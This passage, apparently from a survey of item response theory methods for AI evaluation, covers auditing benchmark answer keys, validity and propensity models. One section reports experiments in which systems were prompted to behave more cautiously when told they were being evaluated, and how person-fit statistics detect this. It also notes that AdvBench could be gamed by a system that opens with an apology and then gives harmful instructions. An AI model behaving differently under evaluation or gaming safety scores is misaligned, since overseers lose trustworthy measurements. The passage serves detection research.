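These percentages reflect GPT-5.4's judgements rather than human confirmation. An item is flagged when strong systems disagree with its answer key, and GPT-5.4, as a strong system, may share their mistakes. Removing it from the cohort hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Land and Bikel also read more than 500 of the most suspicious items themselves. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real faults but sometimes defended a key they considered debatable. They don't report what share of the flags they confirmed.

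The table compares their method with simpler ones, again using GPT-5.4's verdicts and leaving out debatable items.

| How items were ranked | Wrong keys in top 100 | Wrong keys in top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98% | 95% |
| Failures among the ten ablest systems | 89% | 91.5% |
| Lowest 2PL discrimination | 95% | 72.5% |
| Failures among all systems | 80% | 73.5% |

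Ranking questions by low discrimination identifies the worst cases well but becomes less reliable further down the list. Counting how many of the ten strongest systems get a question wrong works nearly as well as the full method, so most of the evidence comes from strong systems disagreeing with the answer key. An evaluator without IRT software could start with that count.

No fitted curve can flag an item that every system fails, because analysts remove such items before fitting. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every system except the reward models (systems trained to rate responses) disagreed with the key. They checked the items by hand and judged the key wrong for 22 and debatable for five. An audit can therefore include the items that every system fails with little extra work.

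Many of the faults came from how the benchmarks were built. RM-Bench, for example, sometimes pairs a one-sentence response with a detailed one to which its makers added a small error. The key marks the short response as better, even when it is too short to be useful. Other errors were copied from earlier benchmarks. The key for a calculus question in JudgeBench is 198.7 metres, an error taken from MMLU-Pro; the correct answer is 209.1. Some multiple-choice versions of mathematics problems list the same answer twice with different formatting, but only one is marked correct.

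### Flags without a human check

Zhou and colleagues used their neural method to look for faults in 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, with only 12 systems. They take a low ceiling as a sign that a question is badly designed, and found many in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions. They take an unusually high floor as a possible sign that systems had seen the answers during training. They report no human review of the suspected items.

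Both interpretations have simpler alternatives. The three benchmarks with the lowest average ceilings also have the three highest average difficulties, and with 12 answers per item, an impossible question is hard to distinguish from a very difficult one. The benchmarks with generally high floors include ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests, so guessing could explain much of the pattern. The analysis can help reviewers choose which items to read first, but it doesn't measure what share of the questions are faulty.

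### Other causes of a flag

A difficult question can be flagged even when its answer key is right, if a tempting wrong answer misleads stronger systems that reason about it while weak systems guess and are sometimes correct. Land and Bikel think this explains why six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond were flagged, since the makers of that dataset kept only questions that two independent experts had answered correctly. But Land and Bikel assumed that all the answer keys were right, so some of the six could still be wrong.

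A second ability can also make a sound item look faulty. Truong and colleagues show that when there are several abilities, the correlation between items $j$ and $k$ has roughly the sign of

$$a_j^\top\Sigma\,a_k,$$

where $a_j$ and $a_k$ contain the items' discriminations and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the abilities. This can be negative if the items depend on different abilities or depend on the same one in opposite directions. In a suite made up mostly of harmful requests, a few harmless requests would probably correlate negatively with the rest, because stricter systems refuse both. An audit that deleted those items would remove the suite's only check on over-refusal.

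Discrimination estimates from small cohorts are also unstable, so a sound item can look faulty by chance. With 40 systems, as on the Thai exam benchmark, a sound item whose true correlation with the total score is 0.1 would have a negative estimate about a quarter of the time. Truong and colleagues found that their flags became more accurate with more systems and more developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations.

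Wrong answer keys can also help expose unusual behaviour in a system. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference tasks in Land and Bikel's data, compared with 38% for similar systems. It probably didn't arrive at so many wrong answers independently. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but the answers can't show which.

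### Measuring how strange a row is

Person-fit statistics look for strange rows instead of strange columns. The most common one, $l_z$, starts with the log-likelihood of a system's answers at its estimated ability:

$$\ell=\sum_j\Bigl[x_j\ln P_j+(1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\Bigr].$$

If two Rasch items have difficulties of −2 and 2, a system with ability 0 has an 88% chance of passing the easy one and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. The log-likelihood is 2 × ln 0.88 = −0.25 if the system passes only the easy item, and 2 × ln 0.12 = −4.25 if it passes only the hard item. Both results give an accuracy of 50% and a maximum-likelihood ability of 0, but the first is about 55 times as probable as the second.

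Longer tests have lower log-likelihoods because they add up more terms, so analysts can't compare $\ell$ between tests directly. The $l_z$ statistic subtracts the value they would expect at that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

$$l_z=\frac{\ell-E}{\sqrt V},\qquad E=\sum_j\Bigl[P_j\ln P_j+(1-P_j)\ln(1-P_j)\Bigr],\qquad V=\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)\Bigl(\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\Bigr)^2.$$

For the two items, $E$ is −0.73 and $V$ is 0.84. Passing only the easy item gives an $l_z$ of 0.52, and passing only the hard item gives −3.84. A strongly negative value means the system failed items it was likely to pass, passed items it was likely to fail, or both.

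On a long test, $l_z$ should roughly follow a standard normal distribution if the model is right and the ability is known exactly, so about 10% of ordinary systems would fall below −1.28. In practice, analysts estimate ability from the same answers, which makes $l_z$ vary less, so taking the cutoff from real systems is safer.

### Systems told to change their behaviour

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether $l_z$ can detect a system that behaves differently because it is being evaluated. The experiment used the 196 standard HarmBench items that remained after cleaning. A system prompt told each system that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The paper calls this sandbagging, which usually means underperforming on purpose, but here the systems were meant to look safer than they normally are.

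Some prompts applied to every item, while others applied only to the kind of harm the system was weakest on or to items containing a trigger phrase. The study set the cutoff at −0.87, which flags 10% of the 171 ordinary systems with scores on these items. The auditor didn't need to know how the suspect system behaved without the prompt.

| Where the system became more cautious | Runs flagged by person fit | Rise in estimated ability |
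|---|---|---|
| Weakest kind of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 (median) |

On HarmBench, ability means the tendency to refuse. A system that becomes stricter on only some items gives a mix of answers that is improbable at any single ability. If it becomes stricter on every item, its answers can look like those of an ordinary system with a higher ability, so $l_z$ often stays normal.

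The study therefore added a second test, which estimates the system's ability from 40 items and compares it with an earlier estimate. It flags the system if the change is larger than the smallest change a 40-item test can reliably detect at that ability. This test caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94–97% of the runs in every condition.

The second test requires a trustworthy earlier estimate of ability, and ability can shift for innocent reasons, such as new safety training. Flagging a system when either test is positive also means a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, because the person-fit test alone has a rate that high.

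The detection rates are rough because each of the three prompt wordings had only 10 or 11 runs. Seven of 10 uniform runs were flagged with the wording that gave the system an incentive to be cautious, compared with 4 of 21 with the other two. The length of the test seems to matter less. On a 100-item test with the plainest wording, person fit flagged all 11 runs that changed only the weakest kind of harm, compared with 10 on the 196-item test.

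The false-alarm rate matters most when few systems change their behaviour. Suppose 5 of 100 systems do so selectively, and person fit flags 90% of them and 10% of the other 95. On average, it would flag 4.5 systems correctly and 9.5 wrongly, so only about a third of the flags would be right. A flag would justify examining the system more closely but not accusing it.

Some false alarms may come from an item with a wrong answer key or from a second ability that the model leaves out, because either makes a strong system's responses look less probable. Auditing the items first should make person-fit results more reliable.

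### Matching an endpoint to a known system

An API endpoint is the address where outside users send requests to a provider's system. Users can't see what is running there. A provider might replace the system or compress it to save money while keeping the same name.

Ability estimates can detect many cases where one system has been substituted for another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared all 8,911 pairs among 134 systems and found that a 40-item test on at least one of its eight benchmarks could separate 99.5% of the pairs. The systems in the remaining 41 pairs had similar abilities but gave different results on a median of 1,052 items across the suite, so comparing individual answers can still separate them.

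The study collected new answers to 500 chosen items from each of 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the stored system whose answers agreed most with the new ones. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct systems. Two other catalogue entries appeared to be the same system under different names. Their answers differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, less than the 10.0–10.2% on which each entry's own answers changed when the study repeated the test.

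Repeated tests are essential because endpoints don't always reproduce their own results. The typical endpoint's results differed between repeated tests on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where a small change in wording can move an answer across the pass mark. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The study concludes that the endpoint's behaviour had changed, because its ordinary variation was expected to account for only 2.0%. The difference would be much weaker evidence if that variation were close to the typical 25%, so the conclusion depends on having measured it well. A match shows only that an endpoint still behaves like the stored system, and its weights could be different.

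The detection experiment used only prompts to change the systems' behaviour and didn't test systems trained to act differently under evaluation. According to the study, prompted changes may be easier to detect than trained ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors using several kinds of method couldn't reliably identify systems that a separate team had trained to underperform.

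## Does a fitted dimension correspond to a real capability or safety property?

Suppose an evaluator fits a 2PL to a test made of harmful requests and reports that a system has a refusal ability of 1.2. On the usual scale, this means the system's estimated tendency to refuse is higher than that of about 88% of the cohort. The number alone doesn't show that systems have a property called refusal ability, or that this one will refuse harmful requests from real users. Those are questions of validity, and psychologists disagree about what it takes to settle them.

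### What makes a measurement valid?

In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed that a test is a valid measure of a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, instead based validity on whether evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares these accounts as foundations for AI benchmarks.

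On Borsboom's account, saying that a system has a refusal ability of 1.2 means that something inside it differs from a system at 0 and causes it to refuse more often. Researchers could support this claim by finding an internal component that controls refusal, strengthening it in the weaker system, and checking that refusals rise across the items roughly as predicted from each item's discrimination. Freiesleben doubts that anybody can do this yet for something as broad as reasoning, because studies of network internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow skills or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Refusal is narrower, so it is a better candidate, but different systems may refuse because of different internal mechanisms, in which case one number would stand for several properties.

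*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* provides some indirect evidence of structure inside the models. It gave 14 language models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and had them predict the same people's answers on six others. In the large instruction-tuned models, directions in the internal activity lined up with the relationships between the scales. But these relationships describe the people whose answers the models were predicting, so they aren't evidence that the models have the traits the scales measure.

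On Messick and Kane's account, the evidence required depends on how the evaluator wants to use the score of 1.2. Reporting that the system refused more of this test than most of the cohort requires little more than correct scoring and a reasonable fit. To predict that it will refuse other harmful requests, the evaluator also needs evidence that the items represent those requests. Deciding to release the system requires still more evidence, including evidence about the harm from wrong refusals, because Messick counts the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Borsboom objects that this makes validity extremely broad. Freiesleben adds that the account gives little help in saying what the test measures.

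Good statistical fit is not enough to satisfy either account. An Ising model with no hidden property can give exactly the same probabilities as an item response model, so fit can't show that a hidden property exists or that it causes the answers. Fit also measures only how well the model matches the answers in the response matrix, but most uses of a score depend on behaviour outside it.

Freiesleben prefers a third and older account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relationships with other constructs and with observable things. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. A network for refusal ability might include a high correlation with other tests of harmful requests that use a different scoring method, and a low correlation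 with mathematics.

Writing down the network requires deciding what "refusal ability" means, which the number 1.2 doesn't show. The strong negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is evidence against the test if refusal ability means telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but supports the test if refusal ability means strictness.

An evaluator can check such predictions with ordinary benchmark results, which is an advantage over the causal account. But when a prediction fails, the evaluator can't tell from the failure alone whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Nearly all capability benchmarks correlate positively, so a theory of reasoning gains little support from correctly predicting that reasoning scores rise with memory scores. It gains much more from correctly predicting a low correlation.

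### Does the choice of model create the ability?

An ability estimate depends on the statistical model used to compute it. Two systems that pass the same number of items always get the same ability estimate under the Rasch model, but one can rank well above the other under the 2PL model. It's hard to see how ability can be a property of the system if it changes with the choice of statistical model.

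Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every scoring method assumes a theory of what it means to be capable, and that evaluators should state that theory. They tested seven small open systems from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, with each question phrased in several ways. They analysed the answers using average accuracy, IRT, and two models that describe a system by the separate skills it has mastered.

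The first of the skill models is a cognitive diagnostic model. The analyst lists the skills each item needs, and the chance of passing is

$$P=\begin{cases}1-s_j & \text{if the system has every skill item } j \text{ needs,}\\ g_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_j$ is the chance of a slip and $g_j$ is the chance of a lucky guess. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" needs both addition and subtraction. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 25%, a system that can only add passes 25% of the time. If the analyst assumes instead that any one of the listed skills is enough, the same system passes 90% of the time. For the experiment, Jo and Wilson let mastery vary continuously. The second skill model, a Bayesian network, also allows some skills to depend on others.

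Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the systems in the same order. One Qwen system was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier. This compares one system on two tasks, so it doesn't show two equally accurate systems getting different ability estimates, although the 2PL model allows it.

The skill models give the objection more support. In the diagnostic model, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor results on a movie recommendation task. The Bayesian network included world knowledge as another possible explanation, and its estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher. Someone who read only one of the analyses could get quite the wrong idea of how well these systems reason about people.

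Accuracy doesn't escape the objection. Besides weighting all items equally, it treats errors as random noise that averages out. Jo and Wilson object that the wording of a question shifts a system's results systematically. They write the score on item $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's capability on the item, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular wording and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same few people wrote them all. If their style costs a system five percentage points, a benchmark of 10,000 items will have a tiny standard error and still be five points too low. Rewording each question several times helps, provided the new wordings resemble what users would write.

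The objection is most serious under Borsboom's account, which allows at most one of several conflicting estimates to be right. Under Messick and Kane's account, an evaluator may choose the model that suits the purpose. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible models and reporting where the conclusions change. A result that holds across these models is more likely to reflect a real property, though all of them could be wrong in the same way.

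### Is the common factor only size or memorised text?

A general factor might be little more than a roundabout measure of size, which is why Kearns included size in the structured capabilities model of BIG-Bench Hard scores. Leaving out constants, the model has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\sum_k\lambda_{jk}F_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad F_{ik}=w_k\ln n_i+u_{ik}.$$

In the first, the log-odds of system $i$'s accuracy on subtask $j$ depend on its capabilities $F_{ik}$, with some measurement error. In the second, each capability depends on the number of weights $n_i$ in the system's network and on a part $u_{ik}$ that size doesn't explain.

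Kearns's conclusion that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for size is stronger than the results support. Size explained less than half (47%) of the variance in the dominant factor of the ordinary model. In the structured model, size explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three main capabilities, so they are about as closely tied to size as the factor they replaced. Including size improved the AIC, but this only shows that size helps to predict scores.

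To test prediction, Kearns left out one of the 19 subtasks and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of systems to learn how those capabilities relate to the missing subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20% on it. A rival method summarised the scores by principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much of the variance as possible and don't allow for measurement error.

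| Predictor | Mean squared error, all 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its average advantage comes from Temporal sequences alone. Kearns reports that the difference isn't significant (*p* = 0.64). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although each subtask contributes one error to each set. A paired test on the published errors gives *p* ≈ 0.18, which is still weak evidence that either method is better.

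The best reply to the objection is that both methods beat size alone by a wide margin, so the factors contain information about a system that its size doesn't, whatever they represent. A correlation with size also doesn't undermine their validity. Children's scores on vocabulary tests rise with age, but the tests still measure vocabulary.

Memorised test text is harder to rule out, because the subtasks all come from one public collection and a developer whose training data included some of them probably had the others too. A factor that measured exposure to the collection would therefore predict the missing subtask well. Evaluators could test for this by writing new items to the same specification and keeping them private. If a system's ability is 1.2 on the public items and 0.4 on the new ones, and other systems show no such gap, exposure is a likely explanation.

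### Do tests built for people carry over?

Many AI evaluations borrow questions from human exams or questionnaires. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the scores may not mean the same thing for AI systems. Item parameters estimated from people, such as English-speaking adults, may not hold for a language model. The constructs these tests measure also came from observing people, who have bodies and social lives, so the traits worth measuring in AI systems may be different.

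The usual check is measurement invariance between two groups, which has three levels. The items must belong to the same factors in both groups, then also have the same loadings (the counterpart of discriminations in item response theory), and then also the same intercepts. If the intercepts differ, equal total scores don't mean equal positions on the construct.

Personality questionnaires tend not to measure the same things in language models as in people. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three language models on two established questionnaires. It concluded that the questionnaires don't measure similar constructs in the models, which may not have those constructs at all. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, systems often agree both that they are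 introverted and that they are extraverted. A general tendency to agree would produce this, and would also distort every correlation between items. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) used a network method to find clusters of linked items in a humour questionnaire. None of the six language models reproduced the four styles of humour that the questionnaire is meant to measure, while subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another.

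A study from August 2026, *Plausible but Not Valid*, examines language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, and warns that an apparent match can be an accident. Researchers often compare two factors with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2\;\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the items' loadings in one group and the $\mu_j$ are those in the other. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match and 0.95 or more means the factors are the same. But on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors, the study found that random solutions could exceed 0.85. The formula also tends to give fairly high values whenever all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one group and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other give 0.86, although the order of the items is reversed. A study should therefore report what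 values chance would produce.

The format of the questions may explain some of the failures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes work that analysed values in free text instead of fixed-choice answers and largely recovered the structure that theory predicts for people. Detailed scenarios also gave more coherent personality results than abstract statements. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks for the systems' own structure instead of the human one.

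Tests of knowledge have the same problem in a milder form. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* found that 18 language models' answers correlated only modestly with people's, and best on reading comprehension. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave a 22-item chemistry test to 931 students and six chatbots. Average scores were close, about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups did badly on very different items. One question was answered correctly by 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs, and another by 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs. Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 items as working differently for students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test.

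The exact count deserves little weight, because the chatbot data are 20 runs of each of six chatbots, which is much less evidence than 120 independent test-takers would give. Also, when nearly half the items work differently, the score on the rest of the test no longer means the same thing in both groups, so an advantage on some items can create an apparent disadvantage on others. But gaps of 40 or 50 points don't depend on the method, so placing these chatbots on the students' scale would be misleading.

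Most IRT studies of AI benchmarks avoid the most serious form of this objection because they estimate item parameters from AI systems. The objection still applies to the names of the fitted dimensions. If a dimension is called "reasoning", readers will expect the whole pattern of strengths that the word suggests in humans. For this reason, Freiesleben would start from the human theory, to keep the technical meaning close to the ordinary one, and revise the theory where the data contradict it.

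### Safety tendencies are not abilities

Under the 2PL with positive discriminations, more ability is always better, but this isn't true of many tendencies. An assistant can be too cautious or too reckless, and hardly anyone might want to use a system with a refusal ability of 3.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band with a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and a system is likely to succeed if its propensity $\theta$ lies between them. Writing $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the chance of success is

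$$P=\frac{\sigma\bigl(a'(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a'(b_u-\theta)\bigr)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2},\qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1.$$

The first factor in the numerator penalises a propensity that is too low, and the second penalises one that is too high. The denominator makes the curve reach 100% in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope $a'$ keeps the curve near 50% at the band's limits, even when the band is narrow.

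In one of their examples, a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). They give this item a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With $a=1$, a system at −1 always chooses correctly, but the rate falls to 54% at 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. A reckless system also fails, because it gambles on the $500.

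A language model, GPT-4.1, sets each item's limits by applying a written rubric, so the scale doesn't depend on a cohort, but errors in the ratings carry directly into the estimates. It is also a strong assumption that success is certain in the middle of the band, because this rules out even a single careless mistake there. The researchers reduced this problem by writing questions that were easy apart from the propensity being measured.

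One study tested 12 systems on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. System prompts pushed each system to seven levels, from −3 to +3. In most cases the estimated propensity followed the prompted level closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included a correlation of 0.12 for one system on introversion. In another case the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, so the answers provided almost no information about how extreme the system was.

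The next test was whether propensities improve predictions of success. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, classifiers given each item's capability demands had an average AUC of about 0.68. Adding the propensity demands raised this by roughly 0.02. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.0015 when the classifiers were trained on items from all six (*p* = 0.38). It was 0.019 when they were tested on a benchmark left out of training, with improvement for 10 of the 12 systems (*p* = 0.007).

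The gain is small in the setting that matters more. It is also more evidence about the questions than about the systems, because the classifiers received descriptions of the questions but not each system's estimated propensity. With only six benchmarks, one or two could account for much of the result.

None of the four propensities is refusal, but the model shows what a refusal scale needs. For a plainly harmful request, no amount of strictness is too much, so the upper limit goes to infinity and the formula becomes the 2PL. A plainly harmless request has no lower limit, so the formula becomes a 2PL with negative discrimination. A band with both limits is needed only for requests in between, such as a question about drug doses where the right response gives general safety information and withholds the rest.

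The best level of strictness then depends on the mix of requests. Suppose harmful requests have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and harmless ones have difficulty 2 and discrimination −1. A system with strictness 1 handles 73% of each kind correctly. At strictness 3, it refuses 95% of the harmful requests but answers only 27% of the harmless ones, so it averages 61% across the two kinds.

### From test scores to deployed behaviour

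For many purposes, an evaluator wouldn't need to settle what refusal ability is if the score reliably predicted what happens in use. Psychometricians call this predictive relationship criterion validity. In Freiesleben's example, a company that wants to use reasoning scores to choose a system for filling in tax forms should first check that the scores correlate with success on tax forms.

The prediction results so far mostly concern other benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on held-out tasks, and Kearns predicted held-out subtasks from the same collection. Predicting performance in real use is a much bigger step. Kearns describes the BIG-Bench Hard tasks as contrived and notes that they don't assess safety. Kearns also cites Andrew Bean and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models' clinical knowledge didn't carry over to their conversations with people. For example,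 a model may know which illness fits a complete list of symptoms but fail to help a patient who mentions only half of them.

For refusal, the obvious study would compare estimated ability with refusal rates in real traffic, but this would be hard to do well. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 conversations contain about ten harmful requests, and an observed refusal rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Searching the logs for suspicious requests would supply more cases but might miss the cleverest attacks. Providers also attract different users, and a system known for being lax may receive more harmful requests, and more skilful ones, than a strict one.

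There are also few widely used systems to compare. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.6 between ability and deployed refusal would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Changing one system's strictness and observing the effect on its traffic would avoid the differences between providers and come closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom asks for.

Jo and Wilson accept that predicting real outcomes may matter most, but they think evaluators still need an explicit theory of what the score means. A prediction that has worked for past systems can fail without warning when developers change how they train models, and a theory gives evaluators some idea of when to expect such failures.

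### When developers train for the test

The most likely such change is that developers start to optimise for the score. Suppose a system has an even chance of passing every item on a Rasch test, and its developer trains it on problems like half of the items. If this raises the log-odds of passing those items by 2 and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 50% to 69% and estimated ability rises by 0.8. The higher estimate suggests a general improvement, but performance on all other tasks is unchanged.

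Refitting the model may hide the change. If all developers train on those items to the same extent, the items look easier, because the cohort's average ability is 0 by convention. If only some developers do, their systems pass the trained items together while the others fail them, and these items can get very high discriminations. The main dimension may then partly measure which systems were trained on the items, even though its name hasn't changed.

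Crude scoring makes it easy to raise a safety score without making the system safer. AdvBench counts a response as a refusal if it contains certain phrases, so a system could learn to open with an apology and then give the harmful instructions anyway. Its estimated refusal ability would rise with no reduction in harm.

A benchmark can remain valid after a system has been trained for it. If the training makes the system better at recognising harmful requests in general, the score rises because the property has changed, and even Borsboom's conditions could still hold. Evaluators can check whether the improvement is general by keeping some items private and using tests with other formats and scoring methods. In the Rasch example, the items left out of training would still give an ability estimate of 0, while the trained items would give 2.

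Keeping test items private doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a developer can report selectively without training on the items. Kearns cites evidence that companies distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, by choosing which results to publish. A developer that tests ten equally able variants of a model and reports only the best result raises its reported score by about 1.5 standard errors on average, purely by chance.
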